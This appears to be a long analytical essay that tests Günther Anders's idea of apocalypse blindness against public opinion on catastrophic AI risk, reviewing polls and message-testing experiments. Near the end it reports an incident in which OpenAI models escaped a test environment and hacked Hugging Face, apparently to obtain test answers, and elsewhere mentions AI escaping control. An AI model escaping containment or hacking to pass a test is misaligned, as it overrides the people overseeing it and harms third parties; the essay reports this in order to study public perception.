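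Imagining one person vividly can also make people less fair to others. In *Immorality From Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995), Batson, Klein and colleagues told participants about Sheri, a fictional girl with a fatal illness who was waiting for a treatment that would make her more comfortable. Participants could move her up the waiting list, ahead of children with a stronger claim. About three-quarters of those who imagined Sheri's feelings did so, compared with a third of those who stayed objective.

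Longer training can change feelings too, though the kind of training matters. Klimecki, Leiberg and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Pattern of Functional Brain Plasticity After Compassion and Empathy Training*, first taught participants to share other people's suffering, which made them feel worse than before when they watched videos of people in distress. The participants then learned to respond with warmth and concern instead, and their negative feelings subsided. This supports Anders's belief that feelings can be trained, but it also suggests that his exercises could exhaust people if they tried to take on the pain of a whole city.

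Nobody seems to have tried the most direct test, which would be to have people practise imagining large death tolls every day for several months and then see whether they respond more strongly to 100,000 deaths than to ten. Practice might instead make them respond less, as happened to Lifton during his interviews in Hiroshima.

### Rules in place of feeling

Paul Slovic drew the opposite lesson from the same weakness. In his 2007 paper on genocide, he concluded that we cannot rely on moral feelings to make people act against mass murder, so we must rely on moral argument and international law instead. He acknowledged that the Genocide Convention, which was meant to ensure such action, had failed, and he wanted stronger institutions that would compel governments to respond.

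Slovic and Lin apply this idea to nuclear weapons, with proposals that don't require anyone to feel more than people normally do. They think fast, intuitive feelings are a poor guide to a decision that could kill millions, so they want to slow the decision down. If a country plans to launch its land-based missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's missiles arrive, its president might have only minutes to decide. Giving up that plan would allow more time. Slovic and Lin also suggest that a launch should require the agreement of at least two people, and that decision-makers should practise with expert guides who help them compare options and likely outcomes.

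In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom made a broader case against relying on empathy, which he defined as feeling what one believes another person feels. He compared it to a spotlight that lights up one person, leaves everyone else in the dark, and tends to fall on people who are nearby, attractive or similar to us. Suppose a vaccine makes one girl seriously ill, but a dozen other children would die if the vaccinations stopped. We can empathise with the girl and her parents, but not with the dozen, because nobody knows yet who they would be. Bloom thought we should care about all of them and use reason to decide how to help, which he called rational compassion.

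Some of the evidence for this view has weakened, because the preference for one identified victim has held up poorly in large replications. But the argument about the vaccine depends only on people needing a particular person to empathise with, not on that preference being common.

Bloom's criticism applies more to ordinary empathy than to what Anders wanted. Both thought empathy was too narrow, but Anders proposed to widen it, whereas Bloom would leave it as it is and base decisions on something else. Which of them is right depends largely on whether empathy can be widened enough to matter, and so far there is little sign that it can.

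### Calculation without feeling

Anders would have distrusted Slovic's remedy because he thought calculation was part of the problem. He wrote in 1956 that once the computers he called oracle machines start to calculate, their operators forget to ask whether the goal can be justified, or even makes sense. The American war planners of 1961, whose analysis was careful, are a good example of what he feared.

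Slovic and Lin admit that slow thinking can go wrong too. They describe a "prominence effect", in which people facing a hard choice between two values favour the one that is easier to defend. National security is easy to defend, so leaders may concentrate on it and hardly consider how many foreign civilians will die. More time to think would not fix this by itself, so Slovic and Lin suggest giving one of the president's senior advisers the job of forcing evidence about the human consequences into the discussion. Anders might have approved of the idea, but he would have questioned giving that job to only one person.

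Anders's objection is weaker against fixed rules than against calculation. A planner who calculates may decide that 20 million deaths are worth it, but a rule against striking first, or against helping to build the bomb, requires no calculation. Anders proposed such rules himself. In the "Commandments", he told people to have and use only things whose built-in principles they could adopt as their own. He imagined a high official in the nuclear programme who examines his conscience and finds nothing especially evil. Anders thought that if the official examined his weapons instead, he would find a wish to destroy on a cosmic scale. Examining the weapons takes honesty, but it does not require the official to feel the deaths of 100,000 people.

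People still need a motive to adopt a rule and to keep it when it becomes inconvenient. Fear can supply that motive for a while, as it did in the campaign against fallout. Since fear fades, campaigners probably do best to ask for a law or a treaty while people are still afraid, rather than try to keep them afraid forever.

### Frightening people on purpose

Even when fear works, the person who spreads it causes other people distress. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* mentions ethical objections to health campaigns that use fear to persuade. The objection is stronger when the audience can do nothing about the danger. A ten-year-old who lies awake because of nuclear war gains nothing from the fear, whereas a smoker who loses sleep may quit and live ten years longer.

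Anders had a reasonable answer to part of this. In the "Commandments", he complained that supposed experts denied ordinary people even the right to fear. People who keep quiet about a danger are also deciding for others, who are left unable to protect themselves or object. His phrase "as thyself" usefully rules out propagandists who spread a fear they do not share, though not people who are sincerely terrified and wrong.

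Sincere fear can also lead people to support policies that Anders would have hated. An American frightened of nuclear war in 1959 might have marched for disarmament or demanded more missiles to deter the Soviet Union. Anders wanted people to fear for everybody, including those on the other side, but governments find it much easier to arouse fear of an enemy.

A danger without limits can seem to justify any response. According to van Munster and Sylvest, Anders concluded in the 1980s that most people were happy to live without imagining the consequences of what they did. His growing pessimism about the imagination led him to consider violent protest against those in command of nuclear weapons. Van Munster and Sylvest call this "a severe intellectual, moral and political failure". Anders's case also gives a reason to doubt that more fear always improves judgement, since few people had practised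 being afraid for as long as he had.

Exaggeration can also mislead people. Suppose the public thinks a danger is a tenth of its real size. A writer who overstates it tenfold might bring the average reader close to the truth, but a reader who already had it right will now think it ten times too large. The writer rarely knows which kind of reader he has, or how large the public's error is. A microscope avoids this problem because its user knows the magnification. Anders announced that he was exaggerating, which makes his method more honest than ordinary propaganda, but he never said by how much.

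It also matters what a writer exaggerates. Describing a burning city in graphic detail can help readers grasp a fact, but exaggerating the chance of war, or the public's indifference to it, misinforms them. Anders hoped that people would one day read his chapter and think, "What superfluous pathos." He was willing to look foolish if the war never came, and nobody should fault him because it hasn't. But his readers could check some of his claims immediately. Anyone who had marched in the protests of 1958 had good reason to doubt that people were incapable of fear, and to wonder what else Anders had exaggerated.

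## Whether the diagnosis fits catastrophic AI risk

When Anders called people blind to the apocalypse, nobody disputed that the hydrogen bomb existed or could destroy a city. People do dispute whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so applying his diagnosis to AI needs more support. Four things would have to be true: people accept that AI could cause a catastrophe, they do not feel how large it would be, this lack of feeling is the main reason they do little about it, and they would do more if they felt more.

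### Belief, probability and worry

Someone can believe that AI might kill everyone, put the chance at 2 per cent, feel worried when a pollster asks, and still vote based on food prices. These responses are consistent, but a headline could make the person look terrified or indifferent, depending on which one it reported.

Most Americans seem to accept that AI could destroy humanity. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents in a September poll saw a moderate risk of it. Fewer think it probable. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument, an American magazine, in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Yet seven months earlier, Android Central (2025) had reported a poll in which most Americans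 expected AI to destroy humanity one day. The difference is probably due to the wording rather than a halving of opinion, since "one day" sets no time limit and people agree to more when the time limit is loose.

An earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked people to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction before 2100. The median estimate was 15 per cent, but the most common answer was about 1 per cent, so a single figure for the public hides a large group who think the danger is negligible.

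Worry is more widespread than belief that extinction is likely. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38 per cent of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35 per cent were somewhat concerned. The question itself may produce some of this worry. In an older YouGov poll, 43 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race in general, but more were concerned about AI and several other specific causes of it. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone who fears that AI will end the human race also fears its end.

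People are much less likely to name AI as an extinction risk when nobody mentions it first. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9 per cent of the British public would name AI, compared with 58 per cent for climate change, 42 per cent for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37 per cent for pandemics, and 25 per cent for asteroids and other cosmic events. In 2023, 17 per cent chose AI when YouGov gave them a list. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI unprompted, or may think of it but not say so because it sounds silly. The survey predates the warnings of 2026, so the figure may well be higher now.

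The newest polls on the speed of AI cover much more than catastrophe, though they are often quoted as evidence of fear. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of 2,140 American adults held that view in a late September poll by the AP-NORC research centre. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same figure, 63 per cent, for February. Someone may want AI to slow down because they fear extinction or because they worry about losing a job in accounting. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers.

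So the first condition holds weakly for many people. They think an AI catastrophe could happen, but most of them do not think it is likely.

### Nobody has measured the felt size

These polls do not show whether people feel how large the loss would be. "Very concerned" was the strongest answer Quinnipiac offered, and a respondent might have given the same answer about losing a job.

A proper test would ask people how distressed they feel about an AI accident that kills 100 people, one that kills a million and one that kills everyone, with the same stated probability for each. If distress hardly rose with the death toll, that would support the second condition. Coleman and colleagues came closest when they compared one city with all of humanity, but they asked about extinction in general and about priorities rather than feelings.

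Changes over time suggest that concern about AI is not stuck at a natural limit. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent today, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The capacity to imagine catastrophe presumably did not grow only among liberals. Anders could reply that both groups still feel far too little, but the limit he described would not explain the differences between them.

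### Why belief does not become a priority

Jain's survey offers the best evidence for Anders's view. Only 6 per cent of voters listed AI among their two most important issues. About 25 per cent thought AI would probably end humanity but didn't list it, and about 2 per cent thought so and did list it. AI was therefore a top issue for about 7 per cent of voters who thought extinction likely, and for between 5 and 6 per cent of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures rough, but expecting extinction seems to have made very little difference to how people ranked AI.

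This looks like the person Anders described, who accepts the danger and carries on as usual. But the question allowed only two answers, so people may also have left AI out because they had more immediate concerns, such as rent. More people named AI when they could list more issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites an October AP-NORC poll in which 35 per cent counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, though 85 per cent named the economy. That poll also followed a month of unusually loud warnings, so the format of the question may explain only part of the gap.

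Jain thinks the danger will seem theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change very fast. Public reactions to the data centres that run AI fit this view. According to EconoTimes, 72 per cent of Americans opposed building one in their community, and 30 per cent of registered voters told Gallup that data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress. Noise from a data centre is trivial next to extinction, so Anders might have seen this as people resisting a small harm while tolerating an enormous one. But a data centre is also easier to oppose, because it has a specific location and a local council can refuse it. Campaigners against fallout from bomb tests had similar advantages.

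Voters may also doubt that anyone would act on their concern. In the poll Labow describes, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Even a very frightened voter has little reason to choose between the parties on this issue if she thinks both would fail.

The public may not be passive. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86 per cent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Agreeing with a pollster takes little effort. A photograph in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) shows a small group with placards outside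 New York's City Hall before a hearing on AI safety. But few people march for most of the policies they support, and the size of the problem is unlikely to explain all of those cases.

The third condition therefore has some support, but several other explanations are possible, mainly distance, distrust and more urgent bills. Testing the fourth condition, that stronger feeling would produce more action, requires experiments rather than polls.

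### A bomb and a forecast

By the time Anders wrote about the bomb, it had destroyed two cities. Survivors could describe what it did, photographs showed the ruins, and physicists agreed on how it worked. The uncertain part was whether governments would use it again. With AI, people disagree about whether a dangerous system will be built, how it would kill people, and whether its makers could stop it.

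The public also disagrees about what an AI catastrophe would look like. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans do worry about AI acting on its own to harm people. In the poll that Android Central described, 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Most respondents also expected AI to destroy humanity, so more than one in ten must have held both views. The two views are compatible, because a machine could help people start a war without being cleverer than they are, but that scenario is very different from one in which a superhuman machine escapes control.

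Anders complained that people who tried to imagine nuclear war saw only smoke and rubble. People trying to imagine an AI catastrophe may not know what to picture at all. This failure of imagination comes from the threat's vagueness rather than its size. Human extinction is equally large whether a bomb or an AI causes it, so size cannot explain why some causes come to mind so much more easily than others. Far more people in the British survey named weapons of mass destruction than named AI. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55 per cent of Americans chose nuclear war from a list of likely causes of extinction, more than chose climate change or a pandemic.

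Unlike the bomb, AI also has ordinary uses. Anders objected when people treated the bomb as one more product, but someone who treats AI that way is largely right, since the same system that alarms its makers can also help a student with chemistry. CBS News found that people were worried about AI but also optimistic about scientific advances, and that they preferred slowing AI to stopping it. That is a reasonable view of something both useful and dangerous, though it would have been a strange view of the hydrogen bomb.

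Anders's idea of a missing brake is harder to apply as well. A bomber crew knows that its bomb will kill people, whereas an engineer who releases a new model normally expects it to kill nobody, and may be right a hundred times in a row. Many people add to the risk, so there is no single terrible act for horror to prevent. Anders's account of divided labour fits this situation better than his account of numbers too large to feel.

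### The builders who warn

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, said in September that he personally put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, though he judged current models to be low-risk. Ortutay and Sanders note that even the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

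In his Compact essay on Anders, Robert Bellafiore finds the contrast between these warnings and the work itself jarring, but thinks it would not have surprised Anders. Bellafiore suggests that an engineer might release an AI that turns against its maker as routinely as a pilot once flew to Hiroshima.

Hubinger and the signatories differ in an important way from Anders's pilot, who was thinking about his refrigerator. They were thinking about the catastrophe and said so in public, which makes them closer to the frightened scientists whom Anders treated as an exception.

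They may also have a reason to continue. Suppose an engineer believes the chance of catastrophe is 12 per cent if only careless companies build advanced AI, and 10 per cent if a careful company builds it too. An engineer who felt the full horror of extinction should then join the careful company. But if the company's presence speeds up the race and raises the chance to 14 per cent, the same horror is a reason to resign. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor its rival OpenAI was acting responsibly. Coxon and Hubinger both took extinction seriously but made opposite choices, possibly just because they disagree about how their work affects the odds.

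Anders would have been suspicious of this arithmetic, with some reason. A 10 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 million deaths on average, and someone can write that down without being disturbed by it. "Somebody else would build it" is also a convenient belief for a person with a large salary, and each company can say it about the others. An engineer who has made a considered judgement should at least be able to say in advance what evidence would make them stop. If they do stop when it arrives, the estimate is guiding what they do. If no evidence would change their plans, the estimate looks much more like Anders's "I know, I know".

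In a 2019 article, *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz drew a different lesson from Anders's work. She was wary of excited talk about AI as a miracle or a horror because it presents AI as something humans cannot master. She wanted to return attention to the responsibility of the people who make AI, and feared that their sense of it would weaken unless people exercised their moral imagination. By her reasoning, a developer who talks about extinction as if it were outside human control may be avoiding responsibility. "Pacing the Frontier" largely escapes this criticism because it asks for a way to control the pace of AI development.

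Bellafiore also uses Anders's idea of "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel beside machines that outperform them. He suggests that some enthusiasts want to build ever more powerful AI so that they can merge with it and stop being merely human. If that describes anyone, the Promethean gap is the wrong diagnosis for them, because they have imagined a world without ordinary people and want it.

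AI developers who warn of catastrophe but keep building give the public mixed evidence, whatever their motives. Someone who sees AI researchers go to work every morning may conclude that the danger can't be as bad as the researchers say, much as the people in Yudkowsky's example ignored smoke because others did.

### Disagreement is not blindness

The word "blindness" assumes that there is something to see. Anders could take the bomb's existence for granted, but a person who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe may have looked at the evidence and found it weak. Calling that person blind treats a disagreement about evidence as a defect of character, and makes it easier for the accuser to avoid answering the person's objections.

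In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with a statement by the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an earlier survey, 59 per cent had agreed and 26 per cent had disagreed. This time the researchers also asked people to explain their answers, and categorised the reasons given by the 31 per cent who disagreed.

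| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will control AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

Respondents could give more than one reason, and most of the reasons were claims about facts or priorities. Some who rejected the idea of extinction still wanted someone to monitor AI carefully. Several of the arguments were poor. One person thought AI had no motive to take over because it has no emotions, and another pointed out that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not reliably take dictation. But poor arguments like these should be answered with better ones. The Siri argument could be tested against new evidence, and after a few years of progress it no longer holds.

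These explanations could be excuses for a fear or numbness that the respondents did not recognise in themselves. Nobody can rule that out from a written comment. But anyone could equally accuse people who fear AI of getting their fear from films.

A defender of Anders can reply that belief and feeling are separate, and that surveys can measure both. Researchers could ask people how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, and then how they would feel if it were certain. Anders's diagnosis does not apply to someone who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 but finds the thought unbearable, because that person is a doubter. Someone who puts it at 30 per cent and is no more upset by the death of everyone than by the loss of one town is much closer to the person he had in mind.

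The two measurements can still influence each other. People tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily picture it, so a person may give an AI catastrophe a low probability simply because they cannot imagine it. Their low estimate would then look like doubt even if it came from apocalypse blindness. Researchers could check by giving half the participants a detailed account of how a catastrophe might unfold, with no new evidence that it will. If that half gave higher estimates than the rest, some of the doubt would have come from a lack of imagination. But this would not show that the higher estimates were right, because a vivid story can also make an unlikely event seem probable.

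## What tests of AI risk messages have found

Anders assumed that people would do more about a danger once they felt how large it was. Nobody seems to have tested this directly for AI, but since 2024 academics, campaigners and a focus-group firm have tested which messages about AI make people more worried, more supportive of regulation or more willing to act. Several of the testers want the public to take catastrophic AI risk more seriously, which may make them too quick to believe that a message works but also gives them good reason to find out which ones fail.

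### Six themes compared

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which AI risks would move people to sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling, so they saw each message about three times on average.

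Messages about jobs scored highest, messages about children also did very well, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, and even among people aged 18 to 24 it ranked only fourth.

This method ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if all six would move people to act. Participants were also predicting their own behaviour, which people do badly. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. The winning theme may therefore produce fewer letters to politicians than its score suggests.

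Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation. Their two co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four believe catastrophic AI risk is real and want the public to demand regulation. They had no obvious wish for extinction to rank last, although that result supports the kind of campaign they recommend.

Extinction also came last in a British trial by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder, describes how the trial measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act after reading about AI harms. On the trial's index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure covers everyone, so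 it does not show whether people who read about extinction signed less often. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a Manifund funding proposal for such tests, Social Change Lab said it wanted evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately.

The two studies found similar results for messages about extinction but not for messages about jobs, which ranked first in the United States and scored only moderately in Britain. Campaigners therefore can't safely assume that the American ranking applies in other countries.

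### Three reasons for coming last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction messages are weak. One is that people avoid reminders of their own death, and defend themselves by dismissing the message or clinging to what they already believe. This is close to Lifton's account of numbness as a defence.

Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts in which AI improves faster and faster feel unrealistic. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every month reaches 4,096 after a year, but someone who expected it to keep growing by 1 each month, as it did in the first, would have predicted 13.

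The remaining explanation is that people engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, but most people have had a job or known a child. Unlike Anders's explanation, this one doesn't depend on how many people would die.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI. Some of their own findings fit the explanations poorly. Google searches about AI and suicide rose sharply after news reports linked chatbots to teenagers' deaths, while searches about AI and extinction stayed very low. A teenager's suicide is also a reminder of death, so people can't simply have been avoiding the subject of death.

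People also seem to need less of a personal connection to a harm than the theory implies. Messages about children ranked second among people who were not parents. People over 65, many of whom must have retired, responded especially strongly to messages about jobs, presumably because they were worried about other people's jobs. A familiar harm may be enough to move people even if they don't expect to suffer it themselves.

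In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation had also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Yet 60 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on human relationships, and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that AI has low salience on its own but can gain salience through issues people already care about. They think this matters because politicians feel little pressure on low-salience issues, which leaves policy to lobbyists and institutions.

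### An incident instead of a warning

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, held in July and August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part.

The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. This difference fits the growing gap between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's polls, though party politics could explain both differences.

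For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with a real incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a sizable persuasive effect and participants stopped seeing catastrophic risk as implausible scaremongering.

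Altman's warning moves listeners only if they trust him, and they may suspect that he is advertising how powerful his product is. An incident gives them something to check. It also seems to have helped people picture the danger, since they began to mention films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

The evidence is thin, however, because the focus groups were small and Engagious does not state how many people took part, what ratings they gave or who paid for the work. The August script differed in other ways too, so the incident may not fully explain the result. The script admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising.

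Engagious also found in July that participants supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of worrying incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives preferred these policies to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. If this holds in larger samples, campaigners can win support for some safety measures without making people afraid of extinction.

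### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

Some critics worry instead that extinction warnings work too well, and that talk of a speculative catastrophe distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 people.

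Hoes and Gilardi had participants in three groups each read five news headlines with opening lines, about either the existential risks, the immediate harms or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February 2024 experiment, with 3,000 Americans, and by 0.25 points in June, with 4,800 Americans. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In February, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. In May, in an experiment with 3,000 people in Britain and the United States, those who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms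 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That drop was borderline significant after correcting for the many hypotheses tested, and it did not recur in June.

The experiments suggest that a few headlines about extinction are unlikely to make people forget about bias or misinformation. They cannot show whether such headlines divert the attention of legislators and journalists, which is a large part of what the critics fear. A parliament may have time for only one AI bill, even though voters can easily worry about both kinds of risk.

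Another result from June is more relevant to Anders. Participants thought existential outcomes were less likely than immediate harms, but rated the impact of each, if it happened, as about equally significant. Human extinction would have a greater impact than misinformation, so this looks like scope insensitivity. But the scale stopped at 10, which may also explain the result, and ratings of significance don't measure how people felt.

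### Fear, hope and belief in a remedy

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans that Johanna Roniger ran for a master's dissertation at Oxford ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). A control group read nothing about AI risk. Three other groups each read a different article saying that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by escaping control. One article dealt only with the dangers, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

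The fearful article raised people's sense of the existential risk the most. On a scale from 1 to 7, it increased the share who rated the risk as extremely high from 2 per cent to 9 per cent, and cut the share who rated it extremely low to a third of the control group's level. Its effect would have been larger if readers had not found it less credible than the other articles. It also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most.

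All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article had the highest average, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. People who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation, and so were people who believed it would work. Roniger thinks this belief may matter even more than fear, much as in Peters, Ruiter and Kok's analysis of health messages.

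Roniger acknowledges that she tested many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing the right analyses. She also used only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. Lightspeed Grants, which funds work on AI risk, helped pay for the study.

In a later comment, Roniger noted that Republicans saw a higher risk from AI than others did but supported regulation less. Such people already think the danger is real, so they would need to hear about a remedy they trust.

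Frightening material may also reduce that trust. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of articles on catastrophic AI risk, one of which compared AI's future power with that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence that testing could make AI systems safe. Their answers about humans losing control of AI did not clearly change, although that is the danger campaigners most often describe. The study compared the readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, but the change in their view of AI's effect on society was too large to be likely by chance.

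Lower confidence in testing is awkward for campaigners because independent testing is one of their main demands. A reader might finish the packet convinced that AI is dangerous and that independent testing is useless.

### Before and after a talk at Harvard

People who know little about AI risk can change their minds quickly. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52 per cent of participants became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic AI risk after reading a three-minute article about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

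*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard in March. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, after which the audience asked questions. Both men therefore had a stake in the event they studied, and Soares had a book and a cause to promote.

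About 180 people attended the talk, and 89 answered surveys both before and after it. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 per cent to 56.9 per cent. The change depended on how much people had heard about the subject before.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
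|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table omits one person who had heard nothing about the subject. The experts were self-described, and the fall in their group came from only two people. That fall may mean that experts found the counterarguments stronger, or it may mean nothing.

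The respondents had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "Everyone Dies" in the title, and their starting average was about three times the 16.2 per cent that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. There was no control group, and Kestin and Soares did not ask what people would do next or whether they still held the same view a month later. The study is reasonable evidence that argument can change estimates in the short term, at least among interested people, but we can infer very little from it about the public.

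### Too large, not believed, not personal or without a remedy

These results could mean that the danger is too large to feel, that people do not believe in it, that it seems to have nothing to do with them, or that they see no way to reduce it.

Disbelief is the best-supported explanation for why people don't worry about AI risk. An account of a real incident convinced people who had not been convinced by executives' warnings. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought extinction less likely than other harms. A talk was enough to raise newcomers' estimates of the risk. The account and the talk gave people a reason to think the danger was real, without requiring them to practise feeling more about billions of deaths.

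The lack of a remedy seems to have more effect on what people will support or do. Roniger's participants were more willing to back regulation if they thought it would work, and the people in Engagious's groups backed specific policies even when they doubted that the catastrophe would happen. The forum post on extinction messages contrasts a London protest against extinction risk, which drew about 300 people, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. Signing is easier than marching, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the petitioners also had a specific decision to influence.

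The lack of a personal connection explains part of the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, but not why environmental harms ranked above job losses in Britain. To most people, losing a job probably feels more personal than damage to the environment.

People rated the impact of extinction the same as that of nearer harms, which is the best evidence that the danger is too large to feel. But no study varied only the number of deaths. In the American message test, messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, though both suggest death on an enormous scale, so scale alone is unlikely to explain why extinction came last.

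Stronger feeling also does not always lead to action. In a preregistered experiment reported in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), people read letters about climate change from an imaginary person living in 2050. The letters increased readers' empathy with people of that time, but did not detectably change their support for climate policies or their donations to related charities. A letter from the reader's own future child did no better than one from a stranger. This was a single experiment about climate change rather than AI, but Anders would not have expected its result.

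### Rewriting one warning

The warning "AI could cause human extinction", on its own, gives readers no reason to believe it, no idea of how extinction might happen and nothing to do about it. It is hard to fault because "could" commits the writer to very little.

The sentence "The people who build AI say it could cause human extinction", which a writer might use to add authority, failed with the conservatives in the Engagious groups. Some of the people who build AI do say this, but the sentence leaves out how much experts disagree. A survey figure would be more accurate. In the 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar permanent loss of power at 5 per cent. That figure conveys both danger and doubt, but it is three years old, and readers may take it as a reason to stop worrying.

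The writer could instead begin with the incident: "In 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and hacked another company." Readers can look this up, but they may infer too much from it. The incident is evidence that safeguards can fail, not that a future system could kill everyone, and the writer should make clear that the second claim is a forecast. It would also be more accurate to avoid writing that the models "wanted" to be free, since The Impact, a political newsletter, reports that they were trying to get the answers to a test. Leaving that out would do little to weaken the message, because Hou and colleagues found that describing AI in human terms made hardly any difference to readers' views.

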